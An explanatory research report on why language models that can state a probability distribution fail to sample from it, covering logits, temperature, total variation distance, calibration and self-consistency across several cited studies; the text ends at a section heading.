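# The gap between stating a probability distribution and sampling from it in language models

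## What does it mean for a model to state a distribution, and to sample from one?

A user can ask a large language model to state a probability distribution, which means listing the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, or to sample from it, which means picking one outcome at random with those probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a choice between A, with probability 0.7, and B, with probability 0.3. GPT-4o wrote down 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B when asked to state the distribution, but it answered A on all 200 separate requests for a sample.

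The *target distribution* is the set of probabilities that the answers should follow. Here the prompt supplies it; elsewhere it comes from real data, such as survey replies. The *stated distribution* is what the model writes out when asked to describe the target. The *sampled distribution* is how often the model gives each answer over many calls, or the probabilities that produce those frequencies. A *call* is one request, independent of earlier ones. GPT-4o's stated distribution matched the target, but its sampled distribution had *collapsed*, meaning that the model gave one answer on nearly every call although the target spreads probability across different answers.

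Each of those 200 answers was acceptable on its own, because A is a valid draw from a 70/30 distribution and also its *mode*, the most likely outcome. The fault appears only when the answers are taken together, so anyone who checks one reply at a time will miss it, as Jang and colleagues point out. It matters to people who rely on many answers at once, such as researchers who treat model calls as simulated survey respondents, or teachers who want the correct option in a quiz to fall evenly on A, B, C and D. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, add the case of a security agent that must choose unpredictably which of four servers to inspect, because an attacker who notices that it hardly ever picks server A will attack that server.

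### From logits to an answer

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The exponential of each logit, divided by the sum of all the exponentials, gives the *token probability*. Decoding software outside the network then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

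So the network does not have to create any randomness. Given the same text it does the same calculation, and the chance comes from the decoding software, as both Gu and colleagues and Jang and colleagues note. The network only has to put the right probabilities on the right tokens. For a coin-like choice the arithmetic is short. If A and B are one token each, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

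P(A) / P(B) = e^(logit of A − logit of B)

A 70/30 draw therefore needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference between the logits of the two most likely tokens is the *logit gap*, measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. A gap of 0 nats gives a 50/50 draw. A gap of 5 nats gives B about once in 150 draws, or once or twice in 200 calls on average.

*Temperature* is a decoding setting that divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the correct gap of 0.85 nats gives a 70/30 split. At temperature 2, the gap halves and A falls to 60%. At 0.5, it doubles and A rises to 84%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. A higher temperature can narrow a gap that is too wide, but shrinking a 5-nat gap to 0.85 takes a temperature of about 5.9, which would also raise the probability of every irrelevant token in the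 vocabulary. The interface that Jang and colleagues used for GPT-4o allows a maximum of 2.

Temperature also never changes which token is most likely. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and asked for one flip. The model put probability 0.678 on heads, so no temperature could make heads less likely than tails.

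Many outcomes take more than one token, so the model has to get a sequence of probabilities right. Gu and colleagues mention "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the model chooses between them at a later token. Numbers can be more awkward. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and the task is a uniform draw from 1 to 100. Twelve of those numbers begin with 1 (1 itself, 10 to 19, and 100) and eleven begin with each other digit, so the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.12 and each of 2 to 9 with probability 0.11. After an initial 1, the number should end there with probability 1/12, continue with 0 with probability 2/12, and continue with any other given digit with probability 1/12. The prompt doesn't give these fractions, so the model has to produce logits that match them.

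A model's logits depend on its training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then turn it into an instruction-tuned assistant through *post-training*, which includes training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Gu et al. and Jang et al. both find that base models are closer to the target than their post-trained versions.

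A further complication arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every text that ends in it. Arabi and colleagues write this as

π(x) = Σ P(y), over all responses y that state the outcome x

where P(y) is the probability that the model writes exactly the response y. Imagine a model whose reasoning settles on A in 70% of calls and on B in 30%, and whose final token merely repeats the choice with near certainty. Its logit gap at the final token is enormous on every call, and yet its sampled distribution is correct. A wide gap is evidence of collapse only if the model has not already made its choice in the text before. This is why Gu and colleagues rely mainly on counts of finished answers, and switch the reasoning off when they want to read the logits of the first token.

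The sum also depends on what counts as stating an outcome. Arabi and colleagues read off the answers with a strict parser, which rejects a response such as "The outcome is 3" because it contains extra words. They penalise such responses during training. When they measure a model's error, they exclude these responses and report their rate separately.

### What "stating" can mean

Several different feats go by the name of stating a distribution, and success at one does not imply success at another.

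The easiest way to state a distribution is to repeat it from the prompt. In the 70/30 case the prompt contains both numbers, so a model that returns them has shown that it can read and copy. Naming a family of distributions and its parameters is a little harder. In one prompt, Arabi and colleagues describe repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551, and ask what distribution the number of trials up to the first success follows. The correct answer is a geometric distribution with p = 0.551. The model can copy 0.551 from the prompt, but it has to identify the family itself.

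Writing out the probability of each outcome requires some calculation. For the same geometric distribution, the probabilities are 0.551 for one trial, 0.449 × 0.551 or about 0.247 for two, about 0.111 for three, and so on. A model can name a distribution correctly and still get these numbers wrong, as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct seems to do. It named the family and parameters correctly for 90% to 100% of the targets in five of the six families that Arabi and colleagues tried. They also asked it to list five outcomes with their probabilities, using a mostly different set of distributions. With one version of that prompt, it gave every listed outcome a probability of zero for 46 of 100 targets. Even the lists that a program could read were about as inaccurate as the model's draws.

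Whether this model has a gap between stating and sampling therefore depends on what counts as stating a distribution. The gap is large if naming the distribution is enough, but there is hardly any if the model must write out the probabilities. Some of the error may come from the format, because a list of five outcomes cannot fully describe a distribution that has more than five. Arabi and colleagues also limit the result to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, because earlier work found that this way of prompting helps larger models more.

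A prompt can also leave out the probabilities. If the question is what share of Americans would choose each answer to a survey question, the model has to supply the probabilities from its own knowledge. A wrong statement may then reflect a lack of knowledge, which is an unlikely explanation when the prompt contains the answer. An intermediate case is a prompt that lists the balls in an urn without giving percentages, so that the model can work out the probabilities by counting.

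Recognising which distribution produced some data is a separate ability from stating a distribution or sampling from one. For example, a model might have to infer the odds from fifty past outcomes. Gu and colleagues observe that software agents often need to do this before they act, but their sampling experiments name the distribution in the prompt. A model that copies "0.7" from the prompt hasn't shown that it could estimate 0.7 from past outcomes.

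### One draw per call, or a list of draws

"Sampling" is also ambiguous. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tests models with *independent requests*, which are 1,000 separate calls that each ask for one number, and with *batch generation*, which is one call that asks for 1,000 numbers.

The two tasks differ in whether the model's earlier answers are in its context. On separate calls with the same prompt and settings, every answer comes from the same fixed probabilities, regardless of the answers before it. In a list, each item depends on the items already written, so the model can write a B to make up for too many As. It can even match the target frequencies exactly with no randomness. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that writes A, A, A, A, A, A, A, B, B, B on every call has the right frequencies, even though its first item is always A. Gu and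 colleagues also try an intermediate arrangement, in which each new request includes the earlier draws.

Researchers disagree about whether a list of examples counts as sampling from a distribution or describing it. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a form of sampling, while Jang and colleagues group a list of 20 examples with written probabilities as ways of describing a distribution. Both choices are defensible, since a list conveys the shape of a distribution through examples instead of numbers, but the same successful list can then count as sampling in one paper and description in another. In this report, "sampled distribution" refers only to separate draws, which a survey simulation needs when it makes one call per respondent.

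### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The *total variation (TV) distance* adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome, and halves the sum. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. The collapsed sampler puts [1, 0] on A and B where the target is [0.7, 0.3]:

TV = ½ (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

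In words, 30% of the probability sits on the wrong outcome.

A TV value should be reported with its target distribution. For the 70/30 target, a TV of 0.3 is total collapse, though it may look like a moderate error. A model that always gives the same answer has a TV of 1 minus the target probability of that answer, which is 0.3 here, 0.5 for a fair coin, and 0.8 for a uniform choice among five. A model that ignored the 70/30 instruction and tossed a fair coin would have a TV of 0.2, which is better than the collapsed model's and just low enough to pass under Jang and colleagues' criterion, which counts a TV above 0.20 as a failure.

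Interpreting a TV score also requires the number of draws, because even a perfect sampler of the 70/30 coin will rarely give exactly 140 As in 200 calls. It misses by about five on average, which makes an average TV of about 0.026. This chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so four times as many calls halve it. It also grows with the number of possible outcomes. A perfect uniform sampler of the integers from 1 to 100 would show a TV of about 0.27 after 200 calls, because each integer gets only two draws on average. That is close to the 0.30 for a model that always answers A when asked to sample the 70/30 coin.

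For this reason Arabi and colleagues report *excess TV*, which is the measured TV minus the TV that a perfect sampler would show on average with the same number of draws. They estimate that average by simulating the perfect sampler 2,000 times. The collapsed coin has an excess TV of 0.3 − 0.026, or about 0.27, and the perfect sampler of 1 to 100 has an excess of about zero. The correction is exact only for a perfect sampler. A model that always answers A has no chance variation to remove, so the subtraction makes it look slightly better than it is.

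Studies in this area also use two other kinds of measure. Gu and colleagues use tests of fit, which check whether the answers could plausibly have come from the target distribution. With enough draws, such a test rejects even a small error, so a failed test does not show how large the error is. Zhao and colleagues also run tests of fit, and they add the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the numbers are. TV, by contrast, treats 6 and 60 as equally wrong when the answer should have been 5.

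When there are only a few possible answers, one can compute the model's probability for each instead of drawing samples. Arabi and colleagues did this for 27 target distributions, each with at most 12 outcomes. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the median total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.37. This error was already in the model's probabilities before the decoding software drew any samples.

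## How does this differ from a model being well or badly calibrated about its answers?

A sampling test compares a model's answers over many calls with a target distribution. Calibration, by contrast, is about being right. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. *Verbalized confidence* is confidence that the model states itself, in words or numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, give a formal condition that amounts to

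Pr(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Checking a model's calibration requires many questions with known answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. To check how well the model samples, we ask it the same question many times, and that question doesn't need a right answer. In a 70/30 draw between A and B, for example, neither is the correct result.

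### Best guesses and requested draws

Suppose a model faces 1,000 factual questions. On each, it assigns a 70% chance to one answer, its favourite, and a 30% chance to another, the runner-up. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate. If the model always gives its favourite, it gets about 700 questions right. If it draws its answer at 70/30 instead, it gives the favourite on about 700 questions, of which 490 are right, and the runner-up on about 300, of which 90 are right. Its accuracy is only 58%:

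0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

A model should always give the answer it assigns the highest probability when a question has one right answer, but always giving the more probable option is a failure when a user asks for a 70/30 draw.

Measuring calibration doesn't distinguish these two policies, because a model can be perfectly calibrated under either. Suppose the model also states its confidence in whichever answer it gives. If it always gives the favourite, it states 70% every time and is right 70% of the time. If it samples, it states 70% for the favourites and 30% for the runners-up, and those answers are right 70% and 30% of the time.

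A model can therefore be well calibrated, sample faithfully, do both, or do neither. In the invented examples below, a model states 70% confidence in its answers to trivia questions, then makes 200 separate draws between A and B, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B.

| Confidence | Sampling | Trivia answers at "70%" | 200 draws at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Faithful | 70% correct | About 140 As |
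| Calibrated | Collapsed | 70% correct | 200 As |
| Overconfident | Faithful | 50% correct | About 140 As |
| Overconfident | Collapsed | 50% correct | 200 As |

Real models are harder to place in this table, because a sampling test fills in only the last column. On the 70/30 choice, Jang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 collapsed, with a TV of 0.30. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of the target, though it failed on all four of their other targets. Neither result shows whether the model's confidence about trivia is accurate.

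### Three numbers called "confidence"

Calibration studies measure a model's confidence in an answer in at least three ways: the confidence the model states in text, the token probability of the answer, and how often the model gives that answer over repeated calls.

If an answer is one token long and the model writes it immediately at temperature 1, the token's probability and the answer's frequency across samples agree, apart from chance. Longer answers break this agreement. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability of a single answer between two strings. The answer's frequency is still meaningful if paraphrases are counted together.

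Reasoning widens the gap between the two numbers, because the final token may only repeat a choice the model has already made. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a measurement by Bahuguna on hard science questions. When a model's answer disagreed with the majority of its own samples, the median logit gap at that answer was about 20.5 nats, as wide as when it agreed, so the token probability did not reflect the disagreement.

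Decoding settings also matter. Under *top-p* sampling, the software keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of p. With p set to 0.7, a model that gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25 answers A on every call.

Stated confidence has no such mechanical link to the other two numbers, because the model writes it as additional text. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the answer with the highest token probability on 37% of survey questions, averaged over three open models. Whether a model can report its own token probabilities is a separate question.

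### How accurate is stated confidence?

Early studies of calibration mainly used token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models, of up to 52 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True". Without examples, this probability was usually near 50%. It became more useful when the prompt contained examples and five of the model's own sampled answers.

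They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right, using the share of correct answers among 30 samples as the training signal. A footnote credits Owain Evans with an example where this signal is misleading. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks integers at random, it will be right about 75% of the time. That score looks like a measure of what the model knows, but it only reflects how the model samples.

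Preference training made one of these models look badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. A 5-nat logit gap on a draw that should be 70/30 is a much larger distortion, and correcting it would take a temperature of about 5.9.

Slightly earlier in 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to write its confidence as text. The training examples were addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. On new questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, stated confidence was off by an average of 16.4 percentage points, compared with 33.7 for the token probability of the answer. A model that splits its probability between several correct primes gives each a low probability, even if all of its probability is on correct answers.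 On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, stated confidence was less accurate than token probability, with an average error of 19.0 points compared with 9.4.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that several chat models could state useful confidence without extra training. Their main measure was the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so that 0 is perfect. The paper describes its result as stated confidence beating the model's "conditional probabilities". Because many of the models did not expose token probabilities, however, the researchers estimated them from the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The comparison is really between stated confidence and frequency. These are the errors for GPT-4:

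| Questions | Frequency over ten calls | One guess, stated confidence | Four guesses, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for several guesses helped most on the two harder sets. Stated confidence did not always have a lower error than answer frequency. On SciQ, the confidence Claude 1 stated for a single guess had an error of 0.265, against 0.216 for frequency. The Claude models used top-p 0.7, so their answer frequencies were probably more concentrated than their underlying probabilities.

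*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) extends the idea of asking for several guesses. The model is asked to list every plausible answer with a probability, add "None of the above" when the list can't be complete, and make the probabilities sum to 1. Its final answer is the one with the highest probability. Compared with asking for a single confidence, this reduced GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.263 to 0.136 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.277 to 0.100 on open ones. Accuracy hardly changed. The much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 0.630 to 0.331 on open questions but remained very overconfident. Without "None of the above", its ECE rose to 0.501.

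Here a model states a distribution and then deliberately gives only its mode. Sampling from the stated distribution would lower its accuracy, as in the 58% example. Wang and colleagues also train models with a reward from earlier work by Damani and colleagues:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best policy is to state c = p, which earns p² on average. The 70% favourite therefore earns 0.49 and the 30% runner-up earns 0.09. A model that always gives the favourite averages 0.49, while one that draws at 70/30 averages 0.37. So this reward favours accurate stated confidence and, on factual questions, the same answer on every call.

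Stated confidence can also carry almost no information about whether an answer is correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, before any further training, stated maximum confidence on 97.7% of questions in one test, although only 57.2% of its answers were correct. The *AUROC* of its stated confidence, which is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, was 0.554. Guessing would score 0.5. A score computed from the spread of the model's token probabilities reached 0.701. So Tian and colleagues' finding does not hold for every later model.

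### When agreement stands in for confidence

A common technique called *self-consistency* involves both calibration and sampling. The user asks the model the same question several times, takes the most common answer, and often treats the share of calls that gave it as a measure of confidence. Using the share this way assumes that an answer given on 70% of calls has about a 70% chance of being right.

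There is good evidence that how often a base model samples an answer matches how likely that answer is to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, even those with under a billion parameters.

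Their explanation comes from how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its most common answer on 70% of calls, but that answer is right on only 60% of such questions. Giving those answers less probability would reduce the model's prediction error on the training text, so ordinary training should already have made that correction. This argument holds only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be spread. It often can't when the answer depends on a long calculation, and base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. The argument also doesn't cover preference training, which has a different objective. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, made calibration much worse.

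On the 1,000 questions from earlier, a base model that draws at 70/30 is right on 58% of single calls. Its most common answer over many calls is right 70% of the time, and about 70% of the calls give that answer. A collapsed model gives the same answer to a question on every call and is right 70% of the time, so anyone who reads its 100% agreement as confidence overestimates its accuracy by 30 points. If agreement is 100% on every question, it also doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, though the model's stated confidence still might.

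Liu (2026) tested this directly in *The Alignment Tax*, using 790 TruthfulQA questions. On 40% of them, all ten sampled answers fell into a single group. Agreement has an AUROC of 0.5 on those questions by definition, because every question gets the same score. The spread of the token probabilities within one answer was still somewhat informative there, with an AUROC of 0.603. With Qwen3-14B, all the answers fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned one. The share was much lower for the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B (5.5%) and Mistral-7B (1.0%).

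These percentages need some care, because a model that is rightly certain should give ten identical answers. They also depend a good deal on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method groups them by shared word pairs, so a base model that phrases the same answer in ten ways can look more varied than it is. When answers were grouped by similarity of meaning, all ten fell into a single group for 79% of the questions instead of 40%.

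Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement among a model's answers indicates correctness, using 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement and slightly higher accuracy. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that agreement similarly fails to indicate correctness in AI agents, and presents this as already known.

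Reasoning, like post-training, can make a model repeat its errors. Althoubi compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made it more likely that two wrong answers to the same question would match. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, that probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This did little harm to majority voting overall, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

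A model that has learned a falsehood would repeat it and also state high confidence in it, so a repeated wrong answer does not prove that the model's answer frequencies differ from its confidence. Telling these cases apart requires comparing agreement among repeated answers with another measure of confidence on the same answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison on TriviaQA with a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model. Agreement with three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, while asking the models afterwards how likely the answer was to be true gave 0.920 and 0.959. This suggests that the models had information about their errors that agreement did not capture, although three samples make a coarse measure and the audit found only nine errors for DeepSeek and eight for Sonnet. Ding's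 comparison is weak evidence for the opposite pattern. On 50 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, against 0.21 for its stated confidence, but the margins of error overlap widely and the stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the questions.

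## Can models sample from a distribution that the prompt spells out?

GPT-4o gave a constant answer to the 70/30 choice, and it also failed on most of the other targets that Jang and colleagues tested. They tried seven target distributions over at most five options, described each in the prompt, and made 200 calls per target at temperature 1. The model reproduced only the distribution that required it to answer 5 every time.

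| Target | Share of calls giving the most common answer | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 5 with 70%, 4 with 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 or 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5, all equally likely | 94% | 0.74 |

Whenever the target had a single mode, GPT-4o gave the mode, perhaps because it treats a request for a random draw as a question about the most likely outcome. That doesn't explain the result for the last target, where all the numbers are equally likely but GPT-4o still gave the same one on 94% of calls.

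The same problem occurred with simpler requests for a random value. For a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 on 78% of calls, and for one from 1 to 10 it answered 7 on 97%. When the most common answer was excluded, another answer usually became dominant. With 42 excluded, the model gave 37 on 52% of calls, and with 7 excluded it gave 3 on 71%. Answers varied more when the request was for a random letter. G made up 47% of the answers, and after Jang and colleagues excluded G, the most common letter was K, at 16%.

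### The instruction does change the answer

The probabilities in the prompt determined which answer GPT-4o gave, but the model never mixed the two answers. With A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, it answered A on all 200 calls. It did the same when the prompt contained no probabilities, so the result for the 70/30 target could have been a habit. To check, Jang and colleagues swapped the two numbers, and the model answered B on all 200 calls.

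The target that splits evenly between 1 and 5 shows the same thing within a single prompt. GPT-4o never answered 2, 3 or 4, as the target required, but it answered 1 on every call instead of splitting its answers between 1 and 5. The model can avoid the excluded numbers in each reply separately, but an even split depends on many replies, and the model has no record of its other calls.

### Ten ways of asking

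A prompt can supply some of the missing record of earlier answers. Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on GPT-4o. One listed how often the model had given each answer over 200 earlier runs and asked it to produce the target distribution. Eight of the ten prompts asked for one draw per call. The other two asked for a description of the distribution, either as a list of 20 examples or as written probabilities.

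The comparison used five target distributions. Three were familiar: the numbers 1 to 5 with equal probability, a fair coin, and the 70/30 choice. The fourth had two peaks, with probabilities of 40% each for 1 and 5, 10% each for 2 and 4, and zero for 3. The fifth gave its five options probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

| Prompt | Mean TV over five targets |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
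| Report of the model's earlier answer frequencies | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
| Same report, phrased as being about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| 20 shuffled examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Explicit sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| **Description:** list of 20 examples | 0.03 |
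| **Description:** written probabilities | 0.03 |

For comparison, a model that always gave the mode would average 0.54 on these targets, and a program that ignored the stated probabilities and picked evenly among the options would average 0.18. All eight requests for a draw did far worse than that program, and the plain request did barely better than always giving the mode.

Only two of the 40 combinations of sampling prompt and target had a TV below 0.20, and neither prompt did as well on any other target. Silent reasoning lowered the TV for the fair coin to 0.11 but left the 70/30 choice at 0.30, the value for total collapse. The warning about mode collapse lowered the TV for the 70/30 choice to 0.125 but raised it for the two-peaked target from 0.60 to 0.78. At least 78% of the answers for that target were therefore 2, 3 or 4, which should have made up 20%. The warning moved GPT-4o away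 from its usual answer, but mostly to answers that should have been rare or absent.

The sampling algorithm failed for a different reason. GPT-4o had to add up the probabilities in order, choose a random number between 0 and 1, and return the option whose range contained that number. For the 70/30 choice, A covered the range from 0 to 0.7. The model applied the rule correctly, but all of its "random" numbers lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time. On the two targets with five options and no forbidden value, it often didn't apply the rule. Its answer matched the option selected by its random number on 37.5% of calls for the equal target and 20% for the skewed one.

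When GPT-4o wrote out the probabilities, it answered once per target at temperature 0, and a random number generator then made 200 draws from those probabilities. On all five targets, the error was smaller than the average error a perfect sampler would make by chance, so the model had probably written the exact probabilities. The remaining error of 0.03 can be explained by chance in the draws.

Wording had a larger effect in a study of simpler draws. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to produce a 0 or a 1. They tested 101 probabilities of a 1, ranging from 0 to 1, with 100 calls at each. When the prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had an average TV of 0.25. One wording that gave the probabilities of both outcomes reduced this to 0.12.

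Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.03 in this test, due to chance. A model that always gave the more likely outcome would average 0.25, and so would one that ignored the prompt and chose each outcome with equal probability. Llama's original score was no better than either of these models' scores, and its best score was still about four times that of a perfect sampler.

Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B with four wordings and found that none worked best for every model. For GPT-4.1-nano, the average TV ranged from about 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the wording. Averaged over all four wordings, TV was about 0.20 for each model. Xiao and colleagues also note that people who imagine a coin flip show a similar bias when the question mentions only heads or only tails.

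These models wrote an explanation before each answer, so the errors did not come from having to answer immediately. Xiao and colleagues also varied the requested length of the explanation, up to 500 words. Longer explanations helped Llama slightly, but did not consistently help the GPT-4.1 and Qwen models and sometimes made their draws worse.

### Newer models and smaller ones

Jang and colleagues repeated the plain request on five more instruction-tuned models, again with 200 calls per target. Here are the TV values, beside those for a model that always gives the mode:

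| Target | Always the mode | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equal | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two-peaked | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Skewed, five options | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
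| **Mean** | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The TV exceeded 0.20 in 21 of the 25 cases. GPT-5.4 did best and had two of the four exceptions, on the 70/30 choice and on the fair coin, where its TV was 0.195 before rounding. The other two were Gemini 3 Flash, which came close to a fair coin, and Llama 3.3 70B, which did fairly well on the 70/30 choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched total collapse on four of the five targets. Even GPT-5.4's average TV was worse than the 0.18 that a program would get by picking evenly among the options.

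GPT-5.4's errors look milder than GPT-4o's. In a separate run on the original seven targets, its most common answer made up 77% of its responses on the 70/30 choice and 46% on the equal choice from 1 to 5. When asked for random integers from 1 to 100, it gave 59 different values in 200 calls, where a perfect sampler would give about 87. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 on every call of that task. But GPT-5.4 can still come close to collapsing to one answer. When the target was 50/30/20, it gave the same answer on 94.5% of calls.

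It is hard to infer a trend from these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much newer than GPT-4o but nearly as collapsed, and Jang and colleagues caution that the comparison mixes differences in size with differences in generation.

All five models could describe the targets accurately by listing 20 examples, with a TV of at most 0.05. Reasoning before answering could affect the sampled distribution, but Jang and colleagues don't state whether any of the models did so. Xiao and colleagues used written explanations but no models trained specifically to reason. Jang, Xiao, Arabi and their colleagues don't report testing any reasoning models released since mid-2026, so their results don't show how those models perform.

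Zhao and colleagues tested sampling more broadly, with 11 models and 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the models failed on every distribution. But some of these failures could be much smaller errors than GPT-4o's, because with 1,000 draws, a standard test at the 5% level would usually reject a model that drew A 74% of the time when the target was 70%.

The audit also shows that models can fail at writing lists. When they wrote 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was only 7%. GPT-4o's successful lists had 20 items drawn from at most five options. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as distributions became more complex and the number of draws grew. So if a list counts as a description, some descriptions can be expected to fail too.

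Small models can make errors that are very different from collapse. For a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct put 0.678 on heads, which gave a total variation distance (TV) of 0.673. A model that collapsed completely and always answered tails would have had a TV of only 0.005.

Arabi and colleagues found that the same model was even further off on some Poisson distributions, which describe how many random events occur in a fixed period. On four of the hardest, its median TV was 0.98, where 1 means no overlap, and its draws averaged about a tenth of the correct mean.

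Larger models did no better within the range that Arabi and colleagues tested. On 100 targets from five other families, such as the highest roll of several dice, the 1.5B model had a median excess TV of 0.59, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for four Qwen and Llama models with 3B to 8B parameters.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better than the smaller 1.5B model when the prompt listed a few answers to an opinion question, each with its probability to three decimals. Its median excess TV was 0.10, against 0.26 for the 1.5B model. The 8B model's weakness on the dice and similar families therefore doesn't extend to every distribution a prompt can spell out.

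Arabi and colleagues also removed the probabilities from the opinion prompts and from similar prompts about drawing balls from an urn. The 1.5B model's error changed little. Its median excess TV was 0.31 without the probabilities, compared with 0.26 on opinions and 0.33 on urns with them. This small model seems to have made little use of the probabilities when drawing, unlike GPT-4o, whose choice of answer followed the numbers in the swap test.

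### Is a correct description just a copy?

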